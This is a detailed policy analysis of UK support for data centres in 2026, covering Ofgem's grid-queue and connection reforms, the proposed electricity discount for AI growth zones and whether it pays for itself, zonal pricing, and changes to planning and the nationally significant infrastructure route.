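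There is little experience to show how many projects would leave the queue because of a fee. DESNZ and Ofgem (2026) reported in April 2026 that connections reform had moved 221 GW out of the main queue, but the reform used tests of need and progress, not a fee. In September, Green (2026), in *UK regulator looks to cut down BESS interconnection backlog*, reported that Ofgem was minded to approve a financial commitment for batteries too, to reduce an oversupply in the queue.

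Ofgem has not set a target for how many data centres should leave the queue or forecast how many will. If half the capacity left, more than 36 GW would remain, about six times what the government wants by 2030. The queue would better reflect the projects likely to be built, and network companies could plan fewer unnecessary lines, but most of the remaining projects would still have to wait for construction.

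### Building the connection yourself

Ofgem is looking at several ways around the shortage of lines and engineers. They had reached very different stages by early December.

| Route | Who decides | Legal position |
|---|---|---|
| Build the connection, then hand it over | Ofgem | Allowed in limited cases; wider rules promised for consultation in autumn 2026 |
| Build the connection and keep it | Ofgem for licences, ministers for exemptions | Needs a licence or an individual exemption; a standard licence promised for consultation in autumn 2026 |
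| Voluntary flexible connection | Network company and developer | Already allowed, but without common terms |
| Compulsory power cuts under strain | Ofgem, with NESO | Under study; consultation expected in autumn 2026 |
| Auction of capacity | Ministers | The government asked for views in March 2026; no scheme proposed |

A developer can build the line and substation between its site and the existing grid, then hand them over to the transmission company, which checks the work and takes them on. At high voltage, this is currently possible only in limited circumstances, such as when the site is within 2 km of the grid and no one else is likely to share the equipment. Ireland has allowed it more widely for over 20 years, and most customers there choose it. Ofgem's *Connect Update* (2026) cites Irish case studies in which developers finished about 11 months sooner and at 20% lower cost. These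 were only some of the projects, and probably the more successful ones, so British developers may not save as much time or money.

In the call for input, 72 respondents supported self-build with ownership, where the builder keeps the equipment, and 25 supported self-build with transfer, although most gave no view on transfer. Owners would control the timetable and could design the connection to suit the site. The obstacle is the Electricity Act 1989, which requires anyone who owns high-voltage transmission equipment to have a licence or an exemption from the energy secretary. The standard licence is written for companies that run large networks.

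Ofgem first considered publishing its interpretation of the Act, but concluded that this would not give lenders enough certainty. It now plans a simpler licence for independent transmission owners. Respondents warned that this licence could take several years to set up, and that rules separating network ownership from other energy businesses might stop some firms from holding one. Ministers could also exempt a whole class of projects. This would be quicker for developers, who would not have to apply separately, but opponents worry that nobody would be clearly responsible for keeping the equipment safe.

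These changes could benefit a growth zone more than they would a single data centre. One arrangement Ofgem is studying would let several electricity users, generators and batteries share a substation owned by a separate company. Large users would also need to connect at high voltage. Network companies already offer this in Scotland, but National Grid and NESO were still working on it for England and Wales in June.

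Self-build can speed up only the last part of a grid connection. If the lines further upstream are full, a developer with a finished substation still has to wait for the transmission company to strengthen them. Developers would also compete with that company for the same transformers and engineers, which one respondent feared could raise costs for consumers or slow other work. But self-build could also let transmission companies spend more time on the upstream lines. Ofgem wants to ensure that other customers pay no more than they would if the network company had built the connection.

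Ofgem has decided to change the rules on handing over equipment through the Planning and Infrastructure Act, rather than through four slower industry proposals. It promised to consult on the draft rules and the new licence in autumn 2026. It hoped to finish before NESO's next application window, which it expected in the last quarter of the year. By early December it had apparently opened neither consultation.

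### Flexible connections

Flexible connections need no new wires at the start, so they could help sooner than self-build. Of the 40 data centre developers who answered the call for input, 24 supported phased (or ramped) connections, but only 17 supported non-firm ones. Phasing suits developers because they build one hall at a time. A 500 MW site that needs only 100 MW in its first year could open while the network company strengthens the line for the rest. If the later stages of the connection arrive late, however, the developer could have customers it cannot serve.

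The main worry with a non-firm connection is how often power will be cut. If a 500 MW data centre running at full power had to halve its draw for 100 hours a year, it would lose about 0.6% of its electricity, which a lender could probably accept. An agreement with no upper limit on cuts is much harder to finance, and respondents recalled local network companies offering terms that allowed very high levels of cuts. They asked for a cap, notice periods and a date when the connection becomes firm.

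Ofgem heard that data centres that train AI models may be able to pause more easily than those that run cloud services. Some developers have proposed an "N-1 connection", which would have less back-up than the grid's security standard requires. The network company could connect the data centre with less equipment, but faults would be more likely to cut it off. In June, Ofgem was still examining the technical risks with the network companies.

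No rule stops network companies from offering flexible terms now. They told Ofgem that they lack the time for special arrangements and fear other customers would accuse them of discrimination. Ofgem replied that the companies can already adapt their offers. A standard menu of agreements would probably achieve more than a new law. Ofgem promised to explain the available types in the autumn.

Ofgem is also considering compulsory power cuts for data centres as a last resort, when the whole system is under stress. Developers say this would make projects harder to finance. The argument for the cuts is that NESO now has to plan cautiously because it doesn't know how much power data centres will draw on the worst day of the year, and that it could safely connect more of them if it could order them to cut back. Ofgem has not said how often the cuts might happen, and expects to be able to give only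 a range. A few hours' notice might be enough for a data centre with batteries or generators, but one without them would have to stop work.

### Auctions of grid capacity

Ofgem admits that it cannot calculate what scarce grid capacity is worth, and an auction would be one way to find out. The commitment fee is the same per megawatt in Slough and in Lanarkshire, so it does not steer developers towards places where the grid has room. Auction prices would be higher where capacity was scarcer. The winners' payments could also reduce other customers' bills, whereas developers who build get the commitment fee back.

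Respondents to the call for input feared that the richest bidders would win everything. They also said that a company might buy capacity with no clear plan to use it, which would recreate the speculation that the fee is meant to stop, and that auctioning places developers already hold would undermine investors' trust in signed agreements.

A few respondents suggested limiting auctions to industries with plenty of capital and to projects that had already passed strict checks, which would avoid most of these problems. If only data centres could bid, and only for capacity that another data centre had given up, ports and housing estates would not have to compete with technology companies, and no project would lose its existing connection date. Ministers would still have to decide whether projects in growth zones should bid like the others or get priority. Ofgem did not include auctions in its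 July proposals.

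## Does the electricity discount pay for itself?

The government also wants to attract data centres to the north by offering them cheaper electricity there, funded by the constraint costs they save. At 2025 constraint costs, the first large site in Scotland would probably save other customers more than its discount cost them. Later sites would save less, and so would every site once new lines open. By early December 2026, no data centre was getting the discount, and the government had apparently not opened the consultation it promised.

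### What the discount is worth

DSIT promised data centres in growth zones up to £24 off each megawatt-hour (MWh) in Scotland, £16 in Cumbria and £14 in the North East. The discounts would start in April 2027, "subject to legislative timetables", and the government would review them in 2030. Only two of the five zones, Lanarkshire and the North East, are in those regions. Cumbria has no zone, and DSIT offered no discount to Culham or the two Welsh zones.

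Scotland gets the largest discount because of where the grid is congested. CMS's *Scotland's first AI Growth Zone announced* notes that the Lanarkshire site lies north of the main bottlenecks between Scotland and England, so a data centre there relieves more of them than one near Newcastle would. CMS also describes the discount as applying to power from the grid, so a site would presumably get no discount on electricity it took directly from a nearby wind farm.

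A 500 MW data centre running at full power all year would use 4.38 million MWh (500 MW × 8,760 hours). At £24 per MWh, its discount would be worth £105 million. DSIT puts the discount at up to £80 million a year, which implies a load factor of about 76%. NESO's long-term scenarios imply about 55% for data centres in general.

| Value of the discount per year, 500 MW site | Running at 100% | Running at 76% | Running at 55% |
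|---|---|---|---|
| Scotland (£24) | £105 million | £80 million | £58 million |
| Cumbria (£16) | £70 million | £53 million | £39 million |
| North East (£14) | £61 million | £47 million | £34 million |

The Scottish rate would take roughly a tenth off a data centre's electricity bill. The Department for Business and Trade's *British Industrial Competitiveness Scheme* (2025), a consultation on cheaper power for manufacturers, puts policy costs for very large industrial users at about £61 per MWh, or 27% of the bill. That implies a total price of around £226 per MWh. Policy costs are about £10 per MWh in Germany and £2 in France.

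The discount is worth only 1.7% a year of the roughly £4.75 billion cost of building a 500 MW site. If a site opened at full size in April 2028 and the discount ended two years later, the owner would have received £160 million. A lender would be unwise to count on more than that before the 2030 review.

### Which charges the exemption might cover

DSIT said that data centres would be exempt from "a portion of the costs that they pay into the electricity system", without naming the costs. Addleshaw Goddard's *Scotland’s first AI growth zone* takes this to mean certain system costs linked to grid constraints. The exemption would then match the benefit, since a site that reduces constraint costs would stop paying towards them.

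However, exempting a data centre from its whole share of constraint costs would provide only a third of the Scottish discount. These costs came to £1.9 billion in 2024/25, and Great Britain uses roughly 250 million MWh of electricity a year, so the share is about £8 per MWh. If constraint costs reach the £4–8 billion a year that Modo Energy expects by 2030, the share would rise to £16–32 per MWh, and the exemption might cover the full discount. But that would happen only if the problem data centres are supposed to relieve had become much worse.

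The other candidates are the levies that pay for energy policies, and the British Industrial Competitiveness Scheme shows how an exemption from those would work. From 2027, the government plans to exempt certain manufacturers from the costs of three programmes:

- the Renewables Obligation, which supports older wind farms and other large renewable generators;
- Feed-in Tariffs, which support small generators such as solar panels on roofs;
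- the Capacity Market, which pays power stations and others to be available when supplies are tight.

Electricity suppliers pay for these programmes and normally pass the cost on to their customers. Under the scheme, a manufacturer must prove that it belongs to an eligible industry and uses enough electricity relative to its size. Its supplier then leaves the three costs off the bill, which the Department for Business and Trade expects to save the manufacturer £35 to £40 per MWh. An exemption from about two-thirds of the same costs would give a Scottish data centre its discount of £24 per MWh. Data centres cannot join the manufacturers' scheme because it covers only manufacturing.

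This does not make the three programmes any cheaper. The department says suppliers' obligations will be "unchanged overall", so others must cover what exempt firms stop paying. For manufacturers, the government has named the sources of funding, which CMS's *British Industrial Competitiveness Scheme (BICS) update published* lists as changes to how renewable subsidies rise with inflation, the end of a carbon tax on power generation from April 2028, and Treasury funding. For data centres, the money is supposed to come from lower constraint costs. Other customers would pay slightly more in levies and, if the policy works, save at least as much in constraint charges.

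The legal changes needed also depend on which charges the government discounts. For the manufacturers' scheme, ministers intend to amend the secondary legislation behind the three programmes, which does not require a new Act. However, the Renewables Obligation is devolved, so the Scottish government has to change the rules in Scotland. If the UK government used the same levy for the zones, the largest discount would depend partly on Scottish ministers. The manufacturers' scheme must also comply with the Subsidy Control Act and the UK's trade agreement with the European Union, and a discount for selected data centres would probably face the same checks. NESO collects constraint costs under an industry code, so exempting data centres from them would require changing the code or passing a law that overrides it.

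### A start date that looks too early

In spring 2026, ministers were still promising a consultation. On 20 April, the energy minister told MPs that the government was bringing one forward (Shanks, 2026, *Electricity*). A week later, the minister said the Department for Business and Trade would run it (Shanks, 2026, *Energy*). Between the two answers, the UK government told MPs that energy pricing had not changed since it announced the North East zone.

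No consultation appears to have followed by early December. The government introduced an Energy Independence Bill on 4 November, but the main measures listed in *Energy Independence Bill* (Holder, 2026) are a ban on new oil and gas production licences, permanent blocks on fracking and coal mining, and community benefit rules for renewable developers. They do not include a discount for data centres, and neither do the four kinds of help that Bot Mutiny found in the Data Centre Covenant. Clark and colleagues told MPs in late November that data centres in the zones "will benefit" from lower energy bills. This is still the policy, but it has not yet become law.

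The manufacturers' scheme suggests how long the rest could take. The government opened its first consultation in November 2025, with the scheme due to start in April 2027, more than 16 months later. A second consultation, on the detailed rules, closed in May 2026, with legislation planned for that autumn. According to Business Wales' *British Industrial Competitiveness Scheme*, the Capacity Market part will not begin until October 2027. If the zones' discount also took about 16 months, counting from December 2026, it would begin around April 2028. The wait would cost developers little, because few large sites in the zones will be using much power by then.

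### When other customers break even

Whether other customers come out ahead depends on a simple rule. They lose nothing if

share of hours with a constraint × saving per MWh in those hours ≥ discount per MWh

This assumes that the data centre uses the same amount of power at all times.

Suppose, using invented prices, that each MWh the data centre uses behind a full line saves NESO £80, £20 by not turning down a wind farm and £60 by not turning up a gas plant. These savings would cover a discount of £24 per MWh if the lines were full for at least 30% of the year, or about 2,600 hours. A site using 3.33 million MWh a year would use 1 million of them in those hours, saving £80 million, the same as its total discount.

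| Share of hours with a constraint needed to break even | Saving of £60 per MWh | Saving of £80 per MWh | Saving of £120 per MWh |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scotland (£24) | 40% | 30% | 20% |
| Cumbria (£16) | 27% | 20% | 13% |
| North East (£14) | 23% | 18% | 12% |

Whether the discount pays for itself depends heavily on the price of gas. Replacement power, usually from gas plants, made up about three-quarters of the cost of constraints on Scottish wind in 2025. Gabbatiss and colleagues cite an official estimate that fossil fuel prices rose by 83% in the year to September 2026, after war in the Middle East disrupted supplies. In the illustration, if the gas part of the saving rose from £60 to £100, Scotland would need constraints in 20% of hours for the discount to pay for itself. If it fell to £40, the figure would be 40%. A discount that looks cheap while gas prices are high could therefore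 become expensive when they fall.

DSIT's paper doesn't include the calculations behind the £24, £16 and £14 discounts. DSIT states only that the discount will be "commensurate" with the savings. Even without a count of the hours, the discount can be roughly compared with the annual cost of constraints. According to Modo Energy's figures, turning down and replacing Scottish wind cost about £1.35 billion in 2025. The £80 million discount is 6% of that.

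A 500 MW site with a 76% load factor draws 380 MW on average. That would avoid 19% of the cuts in wind output if wind farms otherwise had to cut 2 GW, or 9.5% if they had to cut 4 GW. The site would fail to cover its discount if it avoided less than 6%, which would require wind farms to be cutting more than 6.4 GW on average whenever the lines were full. That is close to half of Scotland's total wind capacity, so the true average is almost certainly lower. At 2 GW, the site would save about £256 million a year, more than three times its discount.

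This estimate is generous to the government because Scotland also has bottlenecks north of the central belt, and a data centre in Lanarkshire cannot use wind power stuck behind them. If only half the cost came from bottlenecks that the site could relieve, it would break even as long as wind farms behind those bottlenecks were cutting their output by no more than 3.2 GW on average. The site would probably still pass, but by a smaller margin. Modo Energy's figures are for Scotland, so they don't show whether £14 is right for the North East.

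### Why the saving could shrink

DSIT promised that the discount would mean "no additional cost for other electricity billpayers". In a more cautious written answer to Parliament, the government said it would include cost controls to "minimise the risk" of a gap between the support and constraint costs appearing on bills. Such a gap could arise in several ways.

A data centre also uses power on still days, when it doesn't reduce constraint costs but the discount, as promised, would still apply. On a calm winter evening Scotland may need power from England, and a large data centre adds to the amount. Foxglove's *Data centres planned for Scotland could use three quarters of country’s current* (2025) counted eleven proposed data centres in Scotland, needing 2 to 3 GW, while Scotland's winter peak is about 4 GW. The Capacity Market pays power stations to be ready for those evenings. If the government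 delivered the discount through an exemption from Capacity Market costs, data centres would avoid paying for some of the back-up they make necessary.

The government could pay the discount only in hours when the lines are full. In the illustration, £80 off in 30% of hours costs the same as £24 off in all of them, provided the data centre uses power evenly. Unlike a flat discount, this would give owners who can move some computing to windy nights a reason to do so. But payments that depend on the weather are harder to forecast, and many owners would not want to interrupt their computing to earn them.

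Later data centres would also save less than the first. Suppose the lines are full for 40% of the year, and that wind farms have to cut 1 GW in half of those hours and 3 GW in the rest. The first gigawatt of new demand helps whenever the lines are full. At £80 per MWh, it saves an average of £32 per MWh over the year, which is more than the £24 discount. The second and third gigawatts help only when wind farms would be cutting 3 GW, or 20% of the time, so they save £16 per MWh. With 3 GW of data centres, the average saving falls to about £21 per MWh, and other customers lose money on the discount. Foxglove's count already reaches 3 GW at its upper end. Not all of those sites would be in a zone or go ahead, but the government has set no limit on how much capacity can receive the discount.

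New lines would have the same effect. The Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *The UK’s clean electrification roadmap* (2026) refers to 80 transmission projects that the government considers critical for clean power. It also describes sensors and weather data that let existing lines carry more electricity. National Grid has fitted this technology to 900 km of its network, and the latest stage should save up to £50 million in constraint costs over five years. That is at most £10 million a year, about half a percent of total constraint costs in 2024/25, and the new lines could save far more.

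Network companies justify many of those lines partly by the constraint costs they will avoid, and customers pay for the lines through their bills. If a new line and a data centre could each deal with the same gigawatt of stranded wind, only one of them would save any money, but customers could pay for both. CMS's *Once shaken, now stirred* (2025) notes that the government also plans to change transmission charges to encourage large users to build in better places. A northern data centre might then get both lower network charges and the discount for the same saving.

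Constraint costs may rise before they fall. If they rise as fast as Modo Energy expects, a site opening in 2028 would save more in its first years than it would have in 2025. The 2030 review is therefore well timed. DSIT did not say whether data centres already receiving the discount would keep it if the review found that the savings had disappeared.

CMS reads the proposal as relief based on anticipated savings, up to a cap. If officials fix the rate in advance, other customers bear the risk that the forecast is wrong. Tying the rate to actual savings would shift that risk to the developer, who would then give the discount less weight when choosing a site. The manufacturers' scheme partly addresses this problem, because the government would cut everyone's exemption by the same proportion if the scheme overspent. A similar rule for data centres would protect other customers' bills, but it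 would make the discount least reliable when many sites were sharing a small saving.

### Sites that would have gone north anyway

If a data centre would have gone to Scotland without a discount, it would save the same constraint costs anyway, and other customers would keep the whole saving. Paying its owner £80 million might still leave those customers better off than today, so the promise of no additional cost could be true even though they were £80 million worse off than they would have been without the discount.

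Foxglove found its eleven proposals by searching council planning websites in November 2025, the month DSIT announced the discount. Seven were from one developer, Apatura. Since a planning proposal takes months to prepare, most or all of these developers must have picked Scotland for reasons other than the discount. Scottish Construction Now's *Scotland’s AI data centres to get cheaper electricity under UK plans* reports that DSIT cited the large grid connections available there and the wasted wind power.

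However, a proposed data centre may never be built, and the discount could decide whether a developer finds a customer for a Scottish site. In NESO's *Growing energy demand in Scotland could help lower long term bills*, up to 20% of future data centre demand goes to Scotland only if signals about location are strong enough. That implies the present signals are too weak, but it does not show that a tenth off the electricity bill would be enough.

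The break-even rule can allow for this. If a share of the sites would have come anyway, only the others produce a saving that the discount can take credit for:

(1 − share that would have come anyway) × average saving per MWh ≥ discount per MWh

If the saving averages £48 per MWh over the year, a £24 discount is worthwhile for other customers as long as no more than half the sites would have come without it. If the saving averages £32, the limit is a quarter. The government could reduce the waste by restricting the discount to projects that chose their site after the discount was announced, but that would exclude the developers who are furthest ahead.

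### The dispute over household bills

On 6 December 2026, the Scottish Greens said in *Labour government must rethink "shameful" discounts for data centres bills* that the proposed hyperscale data centres in Scotland would have added £317 to a Scottish household's energy bill if all of them had already been running. Patrick Harvie, a Green member of the Scottish Parliament, called it "absolutely shameful" to consider a discount for data centres while households were struggling with their own bills, which were due to rise by another 26% in January.

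The £317 is an estimate of the effect of the data centres, not of the discount. Even if the discount saved nothing, £80 million spread over 250 million MWh is 32p per MWh, or less than £1 a year for a household using 2.7 MWh. If 3 GW of data centres in Scotland received the full rate and saved nothing, the same household would pay about £5 a year. Cancelling the discount would therefore do very little to reduce a £317 increase.

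The party's statement gives no method for the £317, and the figure is difficult to reproduce. If the whole increase fell on electricity, a household using 2.7 MWh a year would pay £117 more per MWh, about half the full price that a very large industrial user pays now. Scotland shares its wholesale price with England and Wales, so an increase in that price would affect customers across Great Britain. At 250 million MWh a year, they would pay an extra £29 billion, about 15 times the cost of all transmission constraints in 2024/25. Prices might rise that much if several gigawatts of demand appeared overnight with no new power stations to serve it, which may be close to what the party assumed. But developers would add the demand over years, and many of the proposed projects will never be built.

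Harvie's general worry is better founded than the number. A data centre that would not otherwise have come to Britain adds to national demand, so more expensive power stations run more often, and their price sets the price for everyone. If the average wholesale price rose by £1 per MWh, other customers would pay about £250 million a year more, three times the discount for one large Scottish site. They would get some of that back, because many newer wind farms have fixed-price contracts and return the extra revenue when prices are high. The break-even rule leaves this cost out. That is reasonable for a data centre that would otherwise have gone to Slough, since moving it north doesn't change national demand, but the rule understates the cost of attracting one that would otherwise have gone to Texas.

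HM Treasury replies that new users help to pay the system's fixed costs, and the manufacturers' consultation gives an idea of the scale. A site paying £61 per MWh in policy costs would contribute about £203 million a year without a discount, and about £123 million with £24 per MWh off. If the programmes funded by policy costs were no more expensive with the data centre, the full £123 million would reduce what others pay. But some of them, including the Capacity Market, would cost more, and a data centre that merely moved from Slough to Lanarkshire would pay £80 million a year less than before.

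The consultancy BCG estimates that 14 GW of data centres would cut every household's bill by £35 by 2035. It assumes they are built in a way that helps the grid and doesn't require significant new generation. At NESO's implied load factor, 14 GW would use about 67 million MWh a year, more than a quarter of what Great Britain uses now. That much electricity could hardly be supplied without new generation, unless BCG is counting wind and solar farms that developers already plan to build. BCG also wants data centres to pay the costs they cause and to accept limited power cuts, but neither is a condition of the discount.

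The two estimates differ mainly in what they assume about supply. The Scottish Greens' scenario adds the data centres to the existing electricity system, while BCG assumes the system has spare capacity for them. The discount favours regions that have spare capacity on windy days, which brings the outcome somewhat closer to BCG's estimate.

### What a zonal price would have done

With a single national price, wholesale power costs the same in Lanarkshire as in Slough, even when Scottish wind farms are reducing their output. Zonal pricing would divide the market into regions, each with its own price. Prices would be equal while the lines between regions had spare capacity. Once the lines out of Scotland were full, the Scottish price would fall because wind farms there would be competing for too few customers, while the price further south would reflect the cost of running gas plants there.

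Suppose grid constraints split the price in 30% of hours, to £10 per MWh in Scotland and £90 in the south. A data centre running steadily in Scotland would then pay on average £24 per MWh (30% of £80) less than an identical one in the south. This would match the promised discount without a list of zones, an exemption or a forecast by officials. If a new line cut the constrained hours to 10%, the advantage would automatically fall to £8. The owner would also save money by moving work to windy hours.

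Locational pricing would give everyone else in Scotland the lower price too. ClimateXChange's *First Scottish forum on future electricity markets* says it could significantly lower Scottish consumers' bills, speed up the switch to electric heating and transport, and attract data centres and other heavy energy users. Under the growth zone plan, the owner of a heat pump or bakery in Lanarkshire that uses stranded wind power gets no discount, although it saves the system as much per MWh as a nearby data centre.

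Ministers rejected zonal pricing in July 2025 because they worried that it would unsettle investors in the wind farms they needed by 2030, take years to introduce, and make bills depend on where people live. They chose to reform the national market instead, partly through the changes to transmission charges. Like zonal pricing, these changes can make electricity cheaper for large users in the north, but charges set in advance cannot vary with wind output from hour to hour.

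FTI Consulting's *REMA one year on* (2026) estimates what the country gave up by keeping a national electricity price. The study was for the supplier Octopus Energy, which had campaigned for zonal pricing. More local pricing would have brought consumers £54.8 billion to £72.7 billion in operational benefits from 2030 to 2050. Better choices about where to build would have added £10 billion to £20 billion, or £20 to £40 a year for each household. But FTI puts the operational benefit to society as a whole at only £24.2 billion to £30.7 billion, so more than half of the consumers' gain would have come at the expense of others, mostly generators. In the example above, a wind farm that now earns the national price would have earned £10 in the windiest hours, and investors in new wind farms might have demanded a higher return to compensate. Opponents of zonal pricing argued that this could cancel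 much of the benefit.

The discount avoids that problem because it does not change wind farms' revenue. Scottish wind farms would still receive the national price and be paid to reduce their output, while data centres in the chosen places would pay less. If the saving were smaller than expected, other customers would cover the shortfall. Under a zonal market, those customers would have paid less in Scotland but could have paid more in the south.

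## Does planning support speed up decisions, and what do host areas gain?

A data centre needs power and planning permission, which in England the local council normally grants or refuses. During 2026 the government told councils to give more weight to the case for data centres, and let developers ask for a minister to decide instead. Both changes apply across England, not only in growth zones. They may save some developers months, but most large projects wait years for electricity, so faster permission often won't bring the opening date forward. The government has also promised money to host areas, though the largest part had apparently not become law by early December.

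### How a council decides

The developer sends the council its plans, with studies of the effects on traffic, noise, wildlife and so on. The council publishes them, invites comments and asks bodies such as the Environment Agency for advice. Planning officers then write a report with a recommendation, and the councillors on the planning committee usually vote on projects as large as a data centre. By law they must follow the local plan, which sets out the council's policies for development, unless other relevant considerations, such as national policy, outweigh it.

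Councils have 13 weeks to decide a major application, or 16 if it needs an environmental impact assessment, but developers often agree to an extension. If the council refuses or runs out of time, the developer can appeal to the Planning Inspectorate, a government agency, and a minister can take over the appeal. Residents who object to a permission cannot appeal and can only ask the High Court to rule that the decision was unlawful.

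### What has changed for councils

Planners give each benefit and harm of a proposal a "weight", such as limited, significant or substantial, and councillors judge whether the benefits outweigh the harms. English councils must now give substantial weight to the national need for data centres, both in their local policies and in their decisions on applications, according to Clark and colleagues. A council can no longer easily dismiss that need as something another area could meet, but it can still refuse an application if it thinks the harm, to the countryside for example, is greater.

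DSIT had promised "significant weight" specifically for growth zones. The final rule covers the need for data centres in general, so a developer in Slough can rely on it as much as one in the Culham growth zone.

In *Proposed planning policy for data centres, gigafactories and biotech labs*, the law firm BCLP doubted that earlier changes of this kind could "override the weight of local politics", since councillors depend on residents' votes. But it expected refusals to become riskier for councils, because developers would be more likely to win an appeal and a council that refused unreasonably might have to pay the developer's costs.

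Reports in 2025 suggested a much stronger policy. According to CMS's *Powering AI Growth*, qualifying data centres in a zone would have been approved by default, perhaps with fewer environmental checks, unless someone vetoed them quickly. DSIT left this out of its November 2025 package, but called its planning measures "the floor, rather than the ceiling" of the government's ambitions.

| Measure for England | Position in December 2026 | Only for growth zones? |
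|---|---|---|
| Substantial weight for the national need | In force | No |
| Developers can ask for a minister's decision | In force since January 2026 | No |
| National Policy Statement for data centres | Draft, open for comment until 8 January 2027 | No |
| Minister's decision in 12 months, down from 18 | DSIT promised in November 2025 to explore it | No |
| Safeguarded land | Existing powers, which DSIT promised to use case by case | Yes |
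| Call-in of council cases | Existing power; DSIT promised to make councils report more applications | No |

Safeguarding means stopping other development that would conflict with a zone's later expansion. The law firm Burges Salmon describes such a conflict in Redcar and Cleveland, where the developer of the H2Teesside hydrogen plant withdrew its application in December 2025, after a data centre had won permission on the same site. Safeguarding would protect the data centre in a case like this, but the land could stand empty for years if the data centre is never built.

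Call-in lets a minister take a planning application away from a council and decide it. DSIT presents this as a way to unblock decisions. A called-in application normally goes to a public inquiry under a planning inspector, which takes months, so call-in saves time only if the council was stuck or likely to refuse.

### The minister's route

Parliament created the regime for nationally significant infrastructure projects in 2008 to speed up planning for large projects (Thomas and Goldthorpe, *Data centres enter the NSIP regime*). Until January 2026, developers could apply only to the council, however large the data centre (Harrower and Glasgow, *Data centres now Nationally Significant Infrastructure Projects*, 2026). CMS notes that the change followed a consultation in July 2024, and the planning minister confirmed the plan in October 2025 (UK Parliament, *National Infrastructure Planning*,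 2025). The industry had asked for the change, and ministers accepted techUK's call for an opt-in, according to its *Government Statement published on Recognising Data Centres as Nationally Significant Infrastructure*.

The route has these steps:

1. The developer asks the secretary of state for a direction that the project is nationally significant.
2. If the minister agrees, the developer prepares a full application, with an environmental impact assessment where the project needs one.
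3. The Planning Inspectorate has 28 days to accept the application. Residents can then register to take part, and the host council can submit a report on the local impact.
4. Inspectors examine the application for up to six months and have three more to write a recommendation.
5. The minister has three months to decide.

With a few months of preparation before the examination, this comes to the 18 months that DSIT gives as the normal time, though DSIT admits that cases often take longer. A council is nominally much faster, so the minister's route saves time only if a council would be slow or refuse. Suppose a council takes eight months and an appeal against a refusal takes another 14. A 12-month national process would then be quicker on average if the chance of refusal were above about 29%, and an 18-month process would be quicker if it were above about 71%.

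The government no longer requires developers of major infrastructure to consult local people before they apply. Tom's Hardware's *UK gives data centers option to apply for 'national importance' status* says this cuts the timeline by a year. If so, it saves more time than the proposed cut from 18 months to 12. But it also removes the stage at which a developer can most easily change the design.

Successful applicants get a development consent order, which can include powers such as compulsory purchase of land. Robbie Owen of the law firm Pinsent Masons doubts that many data centres will take this route, because most do not need the extra powers. DSIT also expects only "a small number of very large projects" to use it. The most likely users are developers who need other people's land for cables, want a power station on the site or expect the council to refuse permission.

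By early December ministers had directed at least three data centres into the regime. The first was a 300 MW project on a landfill site at Wapseys Wood in Buckinghamshire, according to Computer Weekly's *Bucks landfill datacentre first to get Nationally Significant status*. One in Dartford, Kent, followed in July (Ministry of Housing, Communities and Local Government's *Data Centre Campus, New Barn Road, Dartford* (2026)), and one in Norfolk on 4 December (*Data Centre Campus, Longmarsh Green Energy, Norfolk* (2026)). None of the three is in a growth zone. A direction moves a case to the minister but does not grant permission. No data centre can yet have gone through the full 18-month process, so there is no evidence of how fast the route is for data centres.

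The *Request Document SDC M40 Campus Section 35 Direction*, which appears to concern the Wapseys Wood site, shows how developers argue for national significance. The developer cited 300 MW of capacity, a £2 billion investment and buildings six times the government's indicative size threshold. It said the campus would meet about 5% of the need over five years, which implies a total need of 6 GW, the same as the government's target. By that reasoning, almost any data centre of a few hundred megawatts would be nationally significant.

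### The draft policy statement

A National Policy Statement sets out how ministers should decide applications for one type of project. Its main effect is to establish the need for such projects in advance, so objectors cannot argue in each case that the country already has enough data centres. DSIT promised a draft within three months of November 2025. In June 2026 the minister Kanishka Narayan told MPs it would appear "shortly", and the government published the draft on 28 October, more than eight months late.

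The delay did not stop applications. A minister told Parliament in 2025 that even a draft could count as "important and relevant" in a decision (Parallel Parliament's debate record, *Draft Infrastructure Planning (Business or Commercial Projects) (Amendment) Regulations 2025*). But a developer who applies now does not know what the final tests will be.

A committee of MPs from seven select committees began examining the draft on 4 December. UK Parliament's *National Policy Statement for Data Centres Committee launches call for evidence* (2026) lists its questions, which include whether 100 MW is the right threshold, whether the draft deals with several data centres in one area, and whether it gives local benefits enough weight. The public had until 21 December to reply.

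### How much could bypass councils

*Inside the reality of Britain's data centre boom* (Alexander, 2026), published by the news site The Lead, mapped the sector to find out how many projects would cross that threshold. It counted 154 operating data centres with about 2,100 MW of computing load. Of these, 93 are below 10 MW and only one, near Cardiff, is above 100 MW. Companies that already run data centres plan another 5,335 MW. Sites above 100 MW account for 73% of this planned capacity, about 3,900 MW, compared with 7% of today's capacity.

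Ofgem's figures show a similar pattern in the grid queue, where projects of 100 MW or more account for 93% of data centre capacity. This share is probably higher than Alexander's because the queue includes the speculative projects she left out of her 5,335 MW, and because grid capacity includes the power for cooling.

Developers can choose whether to use the minister's route. The consultation page for the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *Draft National Policy Statement for Data Centres* (2026) says the policy will apply to projects "requesting direction into" the regime, and TLT's *Data centres can be NSIPs after a record DCO year* confirms that data centres "can opt into it". Alexander therefore goes too far in writing that the draft would take these projects "out of the hands of local councils altogether", but telling ministers to start from a presumption of consent,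 which Alexander also describes, is a serious change. Because the route is optional, the 73% is closer to an upper limit than a forecast. Some of those sites may also be in Scotland or Wales, where the route does not apply.

Even so, the option of going to the minister also weakens councils that never lose a case that way, because developers have less reason to accept their demands for a smaller building or a larger contribution to local roads.

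### Scotland and Wales

Planning is devolved, so the English changes do not apply in Lanarkshire, North Wales or South Wales, three of the five zones. Local councils there decide applications, and Scottish or Welsh ministers hear appeals or call in applications. The Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade says the new policy statement "may be of material consideration" in these zones, which means a council can take it into account but need not follow it.

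Scotland's national planning framework already supports what it calls green data centres. DSIT promised only to "work with" the devolved governments on planning barriers. If UK ministers and a devolved government disagreed about a zone, the UK government could offer grid priority and cheaper electricity but could not grant planning permission.

England also plans to give the tax revenue from a new data centre to the local council, while Scotland gives the owner time before paying. According to Addleshaw Goddard, a new Scottish building can get 100% relief from rates, the property tax on businesses, for 12 months after completion. If the building stands empty, no rates are due until a tenant moves in, and the tenant can then claim the 12 months of relief. This helps the developer, but the host area receives no rates from the building until the relief ends.

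### Is planning what holds data centres up?

Some councils have approved data centres quickly. Hertsmere in Hertfordshire approved a very large campus near South Mimms in January 2025, about four months after the application. Northumberland approved the £10 billion campus at Blyth in March 2025, six months before ministers announced the North East zone, so zone status cannot have sped up that permission.

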